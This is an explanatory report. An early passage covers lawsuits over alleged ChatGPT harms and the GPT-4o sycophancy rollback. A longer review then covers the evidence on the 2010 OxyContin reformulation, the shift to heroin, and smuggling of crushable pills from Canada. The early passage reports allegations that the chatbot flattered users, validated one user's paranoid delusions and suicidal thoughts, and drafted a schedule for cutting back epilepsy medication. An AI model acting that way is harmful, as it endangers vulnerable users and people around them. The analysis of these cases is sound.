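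Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. If the allegations are true, the danger was already present in ordinary GPT-4o, and OpenAI's rollback would not have removed it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, he had also told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Parts of both accounts could be true. A chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still give dangerous replies, and those replies may or may not have caused a death.

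Other suits concern delusions. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, was suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT validated her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself in August 2025. If the estate is right, a chatbot that agrees with its user can also endanger people who don't use it.

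The number of cases has grown quickly. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that lawyers expected the total could reach 50 or more. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

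None of these steps decides whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Mondaq noted that in early 2026 the court hearing the Raine case had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Raine a legal duty, whether its product was defective or whether it caused his death. A similar case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, settled before the court reached the merits. A federal judge has refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit while the state cases proceed. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a company may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk of harm to others, which matters in deciding whether it should have warned people.

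Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, as did the attorneys general of eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Their complaints also cover children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so they are about much more than GPT-4o.

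One private suit concerns a kind of failure on which GPT-4o scored better in the Keemans' test. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for cutting back the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Whichever version she used, a chatbot that is good at recognizing despair could still give advice like this.

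Even if the plaintiffs win, we can't learn from their cases how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than GPT-5. People sue over the worst outcomes, so the cases don't include people in similar distress whom GPT-4o helped. They also don't show what would have happened if the same person had been talking to another version.

### What users can notice

People can notice extreme flattery. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle and didn't announce it beforehand, but users' reactions helped expose the flattery within days. Milder flattery is harder to recognise, particularly for someone who enjoys it.

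Most users have no chance to learn how well their preferred version handles a crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people. The other 99.85% could be happy with the chatbot that week without seeing how it responds to such a conversation.

A safeguard for these rare conversations may make no visible difference in everyday ones. OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature from its work on risks that become clear only gradually, and found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without the feature. People in crisis may not notice a failure either because, as the Keemans point out, they are in no position to judge whether a chatbot has recognised how much danger they are in.

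The Keemans suggest that GPT-4o was popular partly because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. This may have produced more moments of striking sympathy, which people remembered, along with failures that they didn't recognise. This is a guess, since the study didn't ask any users. The empathy of o4-mini's replies varied even more, but o4-mini never inspired the same affection, which the Keemans attribute to how few people used it for conversation. They also suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to refer people to a doctor may have felt like care. If so, some users were responding to a real safety advantage of the older model.

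Subscribers also could not easily judge GPT-4o from using it in ChatGPT once the router was in place. The router probably protected them from some of GPT-4o's worst replies, but it did not protect programmers who used the model through the API. Subscribers could tell when the router interrupted a conversation, but they never saw the reply GPT-4o would have given.

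## What followed the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin

Researchers broadly agree that people misused OxyContin less after Purdue replaced the original pill in August 2010, but they disagree about how much the new pill drove people to heroin. Its effect on deaths looks much worse in data through 2017 than in data ending in 2013.

### The old pill and the new one

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid like morphine, heroin and fentanyl. Opioids relieve pain, but a large dose can stop breathing. Purdue introduced OxyContin in 1996 as a slow-release pill that worked for 12 hours, so each pill could hold far more of the drug than an ordinary painkiller. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) puts the strongest pills at up to 24 times a typical dose.

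Crushing or chewing the pill bypassed the slow release and gave a stronger high, with a greater risk of addiction and fatal overdose. Alpert, Powell and Pacula explain in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018) that officials at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), at first thought a slow-acting drug would appeal less to people looking for a high, and the original label wrongly stated that OxyContin was less open to abuse. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading users about the risk of addiction.

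The new pill contains a polymer that makes it hard to crush and turns it into a gel when wet. A patient who swallows it whole gets the same medicine as before. In September 2009, an FDA panel voted 14 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend approval. According to BioCentury's *OxyContin oxycodone regulatory update* (2009), the panel members agreed that laboratory tests suggested the new pill would be harder to misuse, but they did not think it was necessarily safer.

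The FDA approved the reformulated pill in April 2010. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August and began shipping only the new one on 9 August, with no public notice and at the same price. As pharmacies used up their stock, the old version fell from 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 to 0.6% that December. These figures cover only American prescriptions, so they leave out any pills that people got from abroad.

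### What individual users did

Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, surveyed 10,784 people entering about 150 opioid addiction treatment programmes in 48 states between January 2009 and June 2014. Respondents marked on an anonymous form which opioids they had misused in the past month. The share who had misused OxyContin fell from 45.1% in the first half of 2009 to 26.0% in the second half of 2012, then stayed between 25% and 30% until the survey ended. This remainder is residual use, meaning continued misuse of a product after its maker has made it harder to misuse.

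The survey reached different people each time, and a growing share of them used heroin, so these percentages can't show what any one person did. To find out, Cicero and Ellis interviewed 244 people from the treatment programmes in May and June 2014. They asked the 153 who had ever misused the original pill whether the new one had changed which drugs they took.

| Response to the new pill | People | Share |
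|---|---|---|
| Replaced OxyContin with other drugs | 51 | 33% |
| Went on misusing OxyContin | 51 | 33% |
| Had not used OxyContin enough for the change to matter | 46 | 30% |
| Stopped misusing drugs altogether | 5 | 3% |

In the study, only 3% of people stopped, but the interviews would have missed most of those who did, because someone who gave up opioids for good in 2010 had no reason to enter treatment in 2014. The true share is presumably higher, but the study provides no way to estimate how much higher.

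Of the 51 people who switched, 37 described their new drugs clearly enough for the researchers to classify. Of those 37, 26 named heroin, and far fewer had moved to another prescription opioid. Seventeen of the 26 said heroin was cheaper and easier to get than other opioids, and ten said they wanted a stronger high.

Cicero and Ellis also asked 88 people who had gotten high on both versions of the pill how they took each one. Thirty-eight (43%) had mostly snorted or injected the old pill and now swallowed the new one. They were still misusing an opioid, but in a less dangerous way. Thirty (34%) had found a way around the new design and kept snorting or injecting. One had learned how from other users' accounts on the internet and said, "It was time consuming, but it worked." The other 20 (23%) had mainly swallowed the old pill and did the same with the new one. The new design was unlikely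 to stop them, because any pill that works as a medicine has to dissolve in the stomach.

These numbers are small and come from people whose addiction was serious enough for treatment, who had internet access and were recalling events from up to four years earlier. Casual users may have reacted differently. Some people who start by swallowing opioids later move on to snorting or injecting them. The study couldn't test whether the new pill prevents this by resisting crushing, which may be its most valuable effect.

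### Heroin deaths in the first three years

The whole country got the new pill at the same time, so no unaffected states could serve as a comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states where many people had misused the old pill with states where few had. A large national survey, which had asked about OxyContin since 2004, counted people as misusing the drug if they took it without a prescription or only for the feeling it gave. Between 2004 and 2009, the yearly rate ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states with high rates of misuse, such as Rhode Island.

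OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common, but rose slightly in the states with the lowest rates. Nationwide, the share of people who reported misusing the drug fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse had almost no relation to its rate of heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in states where misuse had been high, and the gap was still widening in 2013, when the data end.

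The study's best-known figure is 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse. If one state's misuse rate was one percentage point higher than another's before the reformulation, its misuse then fell by 0.8 points more, and by 2013 its heroin death rate had risen by 2.5 per 100,000 more. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1. A one-point difference in starting rates is larger than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical difference of about a quarter of a point, the extra deaths come to roughly 0.6 per 100,000, which is still a lot because the average heroin death rate before the reformulation was only about 1 per 100,000.

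Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation explains as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The national rate doubled in those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill. The 80% figure is less certain than the comparison between states because it relies on a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse.

It is unclear whether a fall in deaths from prescription opioids made up for the extra heroin deaths. The researchers found signs that deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs fell, but the figures were too noisy for a firm conclusion. They also found no clear change in total overdose deaths. Their estimates for the total all pointed to an increase, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no change or a small fall. Saying that total deaths stayed the same, as some accounts do, is therefore a little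 too strong.

The number of people entering treatment for heroin rose in the high-misuse states by far more than the number of heroin deaths, which suggests that many people switched from OxyContin to heroin. The rise in deaths alone doesn't show this, because even a few people switching could have caused it. Heroin is deadlier than OxyContin, and newcomers may not know how strong a batch is.

Evans and colleagues used monthly data to find when the trends changed. For every possible turning point from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the months before it and another to the months after, then kept the turning point where the two curves differed most clearly. This was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the US government tracks turned downwards at the same time, as they probably would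 have if doctors had simply become more cautious about opioids in general.

They state in their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. They tested for a change in the trend of combined heroin and opioid deaths and found none that was clearly more than chance. That result is consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with a modest net rise or fall in deaths.

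The national figure also doesn't show differences between states. Evans and colleagues sorted the states into four groups by how much oxycodone they had received before the change and how many heroin deaths they had had, which they took as a sign of how easy heroin was to find. In three of the groups, combined deaths grew more slowly after August 2010. In the fourth, which had a lot of both oxycodone and heroin, growth did not slow and may have sped up slightly. The contrast was clearest between the two groups that had received a lot of oxycodone. The new pill seems to have helped only where heroin was hard to find. The pattern is less clear when the researchers add data from 2013 and 2014, after fentanyl had begun to spread.

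### Doubts about the link to heroin

In 2010 and 2011, Florida also shut down many of its hundreds of pill mills, clinics where people from as far away as Ohio could see a doctor and leave with a supply of opioids. Evans and colleagues think this added to heroin deaths in the states whose residents used the clinics, but they estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise even there. Most of the crackdown came a year after heroin deaths had begun to climb, and deaths also more than tripled in states with little connection to Florida. Alpert and colleagues excluded Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia from their analysis and still found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been common.

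In a 2016 review, Compton, Jones and Baldwin argue that the new pill can't be the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain the sudden jump in 2010. In Cicero and Ellis's survey, heroin use jumped in the year after the change but kept rising after OxyContin misuse had levelled off, so something else must have been driving part of the increase. They suggest that the new pill hastened a move to heroin that many opioid users were already making because it was cheap and easy to get. This seems the most reasonable explanation, since it can account for both the slow rise before 2010 and the sharp one after it.

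The most direct challenge comes from a study of individuals, *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (2020), which uses 81,400 adults' answers to the same national survey between 2005 and 2014. All of them had misused some prescription painkiller before the reformulation. The study compares those who had misused OxyContin with those who had misused only other painkillers, to test whether the gap between the two groups changed after August 2010. If the new pill pushed people to try heroin, the OxyContin group should have started using heroin more often.

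Relative to the other group, the odds that someone in the OxyContin group started using heroin fell by 58%, and the odds of misusing any painkiller fell by 21%. There was no clear difference in how many people used heroin or were addicted to it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that large numbers of people tried heroin for the first time because they lost OxyContin, but it doesn't rule out extra heroin deaths. Many people were already taking both kinds of drug. In Cicero and Ellis's survey, 82% of heroin users had also misused a prescription opioid in the past month. Such a person could have responded to the new pill by taking more heroin, and died of it, without counting as a new user. The study also measures only the difference between two groups, so it would miss a shift to heroin that affected both equally. Surveys are also poor at detecting heroin use, because many users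 don't admit to it and those who have died can't answer. Death records are better evidence about deaths, but they can't show whether the people who died had ever misused OxyContin.

### The legal substitute

Graham and colleagues found that Endo Health Solutions filled part of the gap left by the reformulation, although Alpert and colleagues treated it as a gap no other producer could fill, because only Purdue made OxyContin. Endo sold Opana ER, a slow-release pill containing a different opioid, oxymorphone. Like the old OxyContin, it came in very strong doses, and anyone could crush it to get the whole dose at once.

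The researchers used government records that list, by brand, every shipment of opioids to American pharmacies, hospitals and doctors. They converted each shipment into the equivalent amount of morphine to compare different drugs. In the 18 months after August 2010, shipments of Opana ER roughly doubled. By January 2012 the increase equalled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin shipments. This share was about 3% in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii, but nearly 100% in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan.

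The 41% compares two national totals and doesn't count people. Some of it surely came from ordinary prescribing, as doctors moved patients from one painkiller to another. Endo's sales staff had also been targeting doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin, so Opana ER was already growing in the same places. When Graham and colleagues estimated the share by comparing states, they got about 50% with one method, which they consider too high, and 28% with another. They still think misuse played a large part. After August 2010, the main practical difference between the two pills was that people could still crush Opana ER but not OxyContin. Other oxycodone pills, hydrocodone and codeine also had no similar rise, so the demand went mostly to the product that most resembled the old OxyContin.

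Endo then released a crush-resistant version of Opana ER in February 2012, and shipments of the drug soon returned to their level before the OxyContin reformulation. Heroin deaths had been rising at much the same pace in states with high and low Opana ER use, but after Endo's change they rose faster in the states that had used a lot of it. Graham and colleagues interpret this as a second wave of people moving to heroin, some of whom had gone from OxyContin to Opana ER first. They estimate that heroin deaths would have grown by 231% between 2009 and 2016, instead of 343%, if Opana ER use had stayed at its level before August 2010.

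That estimate relies on a simulation, and the states where people took up Opana ER may have differed from the rest in other ways. The order of events is more persuasive, and it suggests that a legal substitute delayed the move to heroin in some states. The substitute also kept prescription opioid deaths high there, which may be why Alpert and colleagues found so little evidence that those deaths had fallen.

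The new Opana ER was safer to have in the house, but for some users it was more dangerous than the version it replaced. It was hard to crush and snort, but people could still dissolve and inject it. The FDA had noticed this and refused to let Endo make some of its claims about deterring abuse. According to several medical reports that Graham and colleagues cite, more users began injecting, which contributed to an outbreak of HIV in Indiana in 2015. An ingredient in the coating was also associated with a rare and sometimes fatal blood disorder in people who injected the pill. Endo withdrew it in 2017 after the FDA moved to have it taken off the market.

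### Deaths after fentanyl arrived

Two members of the team behind the first comparison of states later extended it to 2017. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, used a method called an event study, which measures how the link between two things changes from year to year around a known date. In words, their equation is:

*overdose deaths per 100,000 = state level + year level + (δ × earlier OxyContin misuse) + (θ × earlier painkiller misuse) + unexplained remainder*

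The state level is a fixed amount for each state that accounts for lasting differences, such as one state always having had more overdoses than its neighbours. The year level accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once. "Earlier OxyContin misuse" is the share of people in the state who misused the drug between 2004 and 2009. The researchers estimate a separate δ for each year and set it to zero in 2010, so δ shows how much more (or less) deaths had changed since 2010 in states with more OxyContin misuse. The θ term does the same for misuse of all prescription painkillers, which helps separate the effect of the new OxyContin from that of laws and programmes aimed at opioids in general.

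For total overdose deaths in 2017, δ was 20.4. If one state's earlier misuse rate was 0.23 points higher than another's, a typical difference, the reformulation would therefore have added 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people there that year than in the other state.

This conclusion assumes that, without the new pill, deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states would have followed parallel paths after 2010, once the equation accounted for painkiller misuse in general. Nobody can check this directly, but δ was close to zero for both heroin and fentanyl in every year before the change, so the paths had at least been parallel until then.

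Heroin deaths kept rising faster in the high-misuse states until 2016. From 2013, synthetic opioid deaths also rose faster in those states, and they soon surpassed heroin deaths. Most synthetic opioid deaths involved illegally made fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong as heroin. Cocaine deaths rose too, but almost entirely among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid.

Powell and Pacula then estimated what the national overdose death rate would have been without the reformulation. By their estimate, the reformulation had raised the rate by 1.7 deaths per 100,000, or 14%, by 2013, an increase small enough to fit the earlier finding of no clear change. By 2017 it had added 11.6 deaths per 100,000, more than doubling the rate.

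They argue that the reformulation changed the market as well as individual users' choices. People who had been taking pills of known strength began buying drugs of unknown strength from dealers. The extra demand gave dealers a reason to stretch their heroin with fentanyl, which was cheap and very strong. Fentanyl then got into other drugs, including cocaine, and killed people who may never have taken OxyContin.

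The finding that deaths rose more in high-misuse states is much firmer than the figure of 11.6, for which the researchers again had to imagine a country with no OxyContin misuse. They calculated that overdose deaths there would have slowly declined after 2010, but they acknowledge that this decline may come from extrapolating too far from the data. Fentanyl also arrived three years after the new pill, which leaves time for other causes. If dealers happened to bring it to the high-misuse states first for some unrelated reason, the researchers would have wrongly attributed those deaths to the reformulation. This is less likely because high-misuse states were scattered across the country, often next to low-misuse states, so a difference between regions can't easily explain the pattern.

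Even if existing users moved to something worse, the new pill might have had a long-term benefit if it led fewer people to become addicted in the first place. Powell and Pacula looked at first-time admissions to addiction treatment up to 2017 and found no decline linked to the reformulation. First-time admissions for heroin rose faster in the high-misuse states. Evans and colleagues thought the number of people misusing opioids overall had probably fallen, since far more people misuse painkillers than use heroin. But by their rough calculation, this might prevent only about 120 deaths a year, even in the long run.

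### What the FDA's advisers concluded

The FDA had required Purdue to study how well the new pill worked. On 10 and 11 September 2020, two of its advisory committees met to judge the results. According to the agenda, FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020), they were to discuss whether Purdue's four studies, together with other published research, showed a "meaningful reduction" in abuse, misuse and overdose. The medical news site MDedge summarised the four studies:

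| Data | Result after the reformulation |
|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people in or entering addiction treatment | Snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell by up to 52% relative to other opioids |
| 308,465 calls to poison centres | Calls about intentional exposure to OxyContin fell by up to 28% |
| 63,528 people entering methadone clinics or other treatment programmes | OxyContin abuse by any route fell by up to 27% relative to other opioids |
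| Insurance claims of 297,836 patients given OxyContin and 659,673 given another opioid | No evidence of any effect on overdoses |

FDA staff doubted two of the more favourable results. They couldn't tell whether the new pill or some other trend had reduced calls to poison centres, and they found the evidence from methadone clinics and treatment programmes mixed. Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*, a trade press report on the briefing papers, adds that the staff were unsure whether the new pill had reduced overdoses or benefited public health overall.

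The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting. Most of the 20 relied on the first study in the table, though few rated the evidence as better than moderate. Only two members voted that the pill had reduced OxyContin abuse overall, and only one that it had reduced overdoses.

The votes fit what Cicero and Ellis heard from users. The new design made the pill harder to snort or inject, but people could still misuse it by swallowing it. *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that swallowing was still the most common route among people with an opioid addiction. A safeguard can work well against the behaviour it targets and still make little difference to total misuse if most misuse takes another form.

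The advisers did not vote that the pill had caused harm. Some pointed out that more people had moved to heroin around the same time, but recognised that it would be difficult to prove the pill had led to the shift. Lewis Nelson, a panel member from Rutgers University, called the quality of the evidence "fairly poor", partly because overdoses often involve several drugs. Jon Zibbell, who voted no on snorting and injecting, complained that researchers had not done better studies of how people's drug use changed, despite having had years to do them.

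Another member, the pain and addiction specialist Michael Sprintz, worried that doctors might believe a pill that was harder to crush was also less addictive, and so prescribe it too freely. The new pill contains the same drug as the old one.

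## How the original pill reached users from places that still sold it

The original OxyContin stayed on sale in Canada until February 2012, 18 months after the new version replaced it in the United States. Pharmacies in Windsor, Ontario, still had the old pill when those across the river in Detroit stocked only the new one. Buyers could tell the two apart because, as Pharmacy Times noted, Purdue had changed the letters on the tablet from "OC" to "OP". If enough Americans wanted the old pill, sales on the Canadian side should have risen.

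### The surge beside the Detroit–Windsor tunnel

In *Reformulation of controlled-release oxycodone and pharmacy dispensing patterns near the US–Canada border* (2012), Gomes, Paterson and colleagues looked for such a rise in Windsor, Sarnia and Niagara Falls, the three Ontario cities with the busiest crossings. They used postal codes to define an area around each crossing, treating two neighbouring bridges as one. Using records from a large sample of pharmacies, they estimated how many OxyContin tablets pharmacies in each area dispensed every month from April 2010 to February 2012.

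Dispensing of the original pill stayed fairly steady in four of the five areas. In the fifth, around the Canadian end of the tunnel to Detroit, it rose from 505 tablets per 1,000 residents in July 2010 to 1,969 in February 2011. That area had about 26,000 residents and 14 pharmacies.

The researchers estimated the excess by treating the 13,205 tablets that these pharmacies dispensed in July 2010 as the normal monthly amount. They subtracted it from each month's total between August 2010 and October 2011, and the differences added up to 242,075 tablets.

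In March 2011, Ontario's regulator for doctors warned physicians around Windsor that people might be seeking the drug for misuse or resale, and in April the regulator for pharmacists posted a similar alert. The rate had fallen to 1,683 tablets per 1,000 residents by April, and it returned to its early 2010 level by November. Gomes and colleagues knew of no other action by regulators or police that could explain the fall, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the warnings caused it.

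The pharmacy records also don't show who took the tablets or where they went. David Juurlink, one of the researchers, was less cautious when interviewed for the Global News article *OxyContin prescriptions rose at border when taken off US market*. He called diversion into the United States the only plausible explanation and suspected organised crime. Windsor had a serious opioid problem of its own, but local demand probably wouldn't have quadrupled sales at one end of the city while leaving sales at the other end unchanged.

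The Ambassador Bridge also connects Windsor to Detroit, about 3 kilometres from the tunnel. The area around the bridge had a similar population and number of pharmacies to the area around the tunnel, but dispensing there barely changed. The tunnel leads straight into downtown Detroit and carries no large trucks, while the bridge is a major freight route that joins a highway. Gomes and colleagues suggest that a small number of people may have caused the whole surge. This seems likely, since thousands of users making their own trips would probably have used both crossings.

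Whoever collected the tablets needed prescriptions from doctors licensed in Canada. These were apparently not hard to get. In February 2011, the month of the peak, the Windsor Star's *Prescription Drug Abuse Skyrockets In Windsor Area* (2011) reported that nothing stopped a patient in Ontario from getting prescriptions from several doctors. The province had passed a law to let it track prescriptions, but the system was not yet running.

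### Crushable generics and no second surge

Crushable pills were soon on sale again in Canada. Purdue's patent on the original expired in November 2012, and Health Canada, the drug regulator, approved cheaper generic copies with no protection against crushing. The FDA refused to approve such copies in the United States. Juurlink had predicted that Canadian approval would repeat the Windsor surge across the country, perhaps sending the drug into the United States "on a massive scale".

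The original pill didn't reach users from places that still sold it. In *Retrospective analysis of trends in dispensing long-acting non–tamper-resistant oxycodone*, Gomes, Paterson and colleagues (2015) examined dispensing near 113 border crossings, grouped into 50 areas, from February 2012 to January 2014. Between the arrival of crushable generics and the end of the study, dispensing of long-acting oxycodone fell by 15% in Ontario's border areas and 21% in British Columbia's. It rose by 45% in Alberta's and 92% in Saskatchewan's, but pharmacies there dispensed only 3,341 crushable generic tablets in total, too few to explain those increases.

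Dispensing near the Detroit–Windsor tunnel rose by 48%, but not until October 2013. This was about 3,300 extra tablets a month, roughly a fifth of the monthly average during the first surge. Gomes and colleagues don't regard it as a sign of large-scale trafficking.

They suggest that the people behind the first surge now knew that someone was watching. Pharmacists and doctors had also received warnings. This explanation fits the tunnel area well. It is less clear why no surge appeared elsewhere, because the regulators had aimed their first warning at Windsor. Perhaps few other places had people ready to organise one, since the first surge had also been confined to a single area.

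Another possible reason is that the generics never became the usual product. Gomes, Jain and colleagues (2018) found in *Trends and uptake of new formulations of controlled‐release oxycodone in Canada* that generics made up 16% of the controlled-release oxycodone tablets dispensed nationally in July 2013, and no more than 20% at any time up to April 2016. Most provinces' public drug plans would not pay for them. Before 2012, anyone who filled an OxyContin prescription got a crushable pill. A customer who wanted one in 2013 usually had to get a particular version, and a sudden increase in such requests might have attracted attention.

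The lack of public coverage can't be the whole explanation. Quebec's drug plan did pay for the generics, which made up 29% of tablets in its border areas, yet total dispensing there fell slightly. People buying pills to resell could also pay cash. A hundred generic 20-milligram tablets cost about $66 plus the pharmacist's fee. American buyers were reporting street prices of about $1 per milligram, so the same hundred tablets would have sold for about $2,000.

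American demand may also have shrunk by late 2012, because some users had moved to heroin. Gomes and colleagues mention this possibility in their 2015 study but had no American data to test it.

Their method could detect only large amounts leaving pharmacies near the border on prescription, so it would also have missed smuggled pills that were stolen or bought in small amounts across many towns. Global News reported in *How pilfered Canadian pills are fuelling a U.S. health crisis* that one Ontario pharmacy employee had stolen 19,237 oxycodone tablets before being caught.

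### What buyers paid

Street prices give some idea of how much people wanted the old pill. Most of the figures come from the RADARS System, an American network that monitors prescription drug misuse. One part collects reports from police officers who investigate diversion. Another, StreetRx, is a website where people anonymously enter what they paid for a drug or heard someone else paid.

The published price comparisons differ because they use different reports, years and kinds of average. *A comparison of the street price of original and reformulated OxyContin* (Severtson, Bucher Bartelson and colleagues) used 774 police reports, including prices from informants and undercover purchases. *Sustained Reduction of Diversion and Abuse* (Severtson, Ellis and colleagues, 2016) used 3,537 entries from StreetRx. *Appearance of Canadian Oxycodone Extended Release Products in the United States* (RADARS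 System, 2014) also used StreetRx but included Canadian generics. The table gives American prices per milligram.

| Reports and period | Crushable pill | New OxyContin | How much less the new pill cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 2011 | Original OxyContin | No price stated | 19% |
| StreetRx, 2011 | Original OxyContin, $1.40 | $0.89 | 36% |
| StreetRx, 2015 | Original OxyContin, $0.61 | $0.53 | 13% |
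| StreetRx, July 2012 to December 2013 | Original OxyContin and Canadian generics, $1.00 | $0.63 | 37% |

The first three rows use geometric means, which are averages that limit the influence of a few very high prices. The last row uses medians and comes from a RADARS report. That report concludes that buyers paid 25% to 30% extra for crushable pills, but its American prices imply nearly 60% extra. Another summary from the RADARS System puts the discount on new pills at 27% to 38%, but it covers Opana ER as well as OxyContin.

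The prices that buyers report anonymously on the website agree with prices from police, at least across different drugs, although nobody checks which pill the buyer had. *Crowdsourcing Black Market Prices For Prescription Opioids* reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two sources, where 1 would mean that both ranked the drugs in the same order.

Both pills contain the same medicine, so much of the price gap probably reflects what buyers would pay for a pill they could crush. The original's scarcity may also explain some of it. The police-based study, two of whose six authors worked for Purdue, acknowledges that it can't separate supply from demand. It also found that the new pill cost 27% less than immediate-release oxycodone, which pharmacies still sold. That discount is harder to attribute to scarcity and suggests that buyers liked the new pill less.

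By 2015 the original sold for less than half its 2011 price. If people had still wanted it as much, the price should have risen as supplies ran out. Severtson and colleagues suggest that buyers had begun to suspect fakes, since they knew Purdue no longer made the original, and that strong, cheap heroin had become easier to find. If they are right about heroin, the falling price supports the idea that some users had moved on before the Canadian generics could attract them.

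In 2011 the new pill still sold for nearly two-thirds of the original's price on StreetRx, which fits surveys of people in treatment that had found some still used it.

Some people wanted the old pill for pain relief. Peter Watson, a Toronto neurologist, told reporters in 2012 that two-thirds of the 50 patients he had surveyed found the new version less effective. A survey of one doctor's patients can't show that the new pill was worse, but the patients who found it less effective had a reason to seek the original that was unrelated to crushing it.

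### Canadian pills in American cities

The generics reached the United States, apparently in small amounts. StreetRx received 39 American reports of crushable Canadian oxycodone between July 2012 and December 2013. Severtson, Besharat and colleagues, in *Transborder trafficking of prescription opioids in Canada and the United States*, counted 173 reports of Canadian extended-release oxycodone between June 2012 and October 2014, all but four for crushable pills. These made up 7% of the American price reports for extended-release oxycodone. In a separate survey of 256 Americans seeking treatment for opioid dependence, 22 had obtained or used OxyContin or its crush-resistant replacement from Canada.

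The trade continued for years. May, Schwarz and Iwanicki (2019), in *Cross-border trafficking of prescription oxycodone products manufactured in Canada*, counted 617 reports of Canadian oxycodone between August 2016 and September 2018, 97% of them for crushable pills. In 508 cases, the person confirmed acquiring the drug in the United States. The reports came from all over the country, generally more from states with more people. Most of these buyers evidently did not drive to Canada. The pills were already passing through dealers far from the border, where researchers studying Canadian border pharmacies would not find them.

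These counts can't measure how many pills crossed the border, because people choose whether to report a purchase. In the CTV News article *Pressure on Canada to ban outdated opioid painkillers*, Richard Dart, who runs the RADARS System, said the United States was "not being flooded", although he thought the supply was too steady to have come from a single smuggled suitcase.

Purdue had a commercial interest in this evidence because it held a new patent on the crush-resistant pill, and a Canadian ban on crushable generics would have removed its cheaper competitors. Purdue took part in the conference where Dart's group presented the first 39 reports. At about the same time, American officials and six New England governors were pressing Canada to act. But Dart described a small flow, which helped the case for a ban less than a claim of mass smuggling would have.

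### The five-year fall in diversion

In the United States, reports of OxyContin diversion fell by 53% relative to population in the first 18 months after the reformulation, according to *Reduced abuse, therapeutic errors, and diversion following reformulation of extended-release oxycodone* (2013). The reports come from the RADARS System, which counts the new cases that police diversion investigators open through arrests, undercover purchases or investigations of doctors.

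Severtson and colleagues later extended the comparison to five years. They compared the rate in the year before the new pill with a rate for spring 2015, which they estimated from the trend since 2011. The quarterly rate of OxyContin cases fell by 89%, from 0.195 to 0.021 per 100,000 people. The rate for the other prescription opioids as a group fell by 27%.

Doctors were also writing about 25% fewer OxyContin prescriptions by 2015, which left less of the drug to divert. But cases per prescription also fell, by 86%, so the smaller supply explains only a little of the drop.

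The new pill may not have caused all of the later decline. States were expanding their prescription monitoring and closing pill mills during these years, and police may have turned their attention to heroin. The early drop is the best evidence that the reformulation itself mattered, because Severtson and colleagues knew of no other major measure in late 2010 or early 2011 that would have affected OxyContin alone. Diversion of other opioids rose at first and then fell, which suggests that some of the trade moved to different pills.

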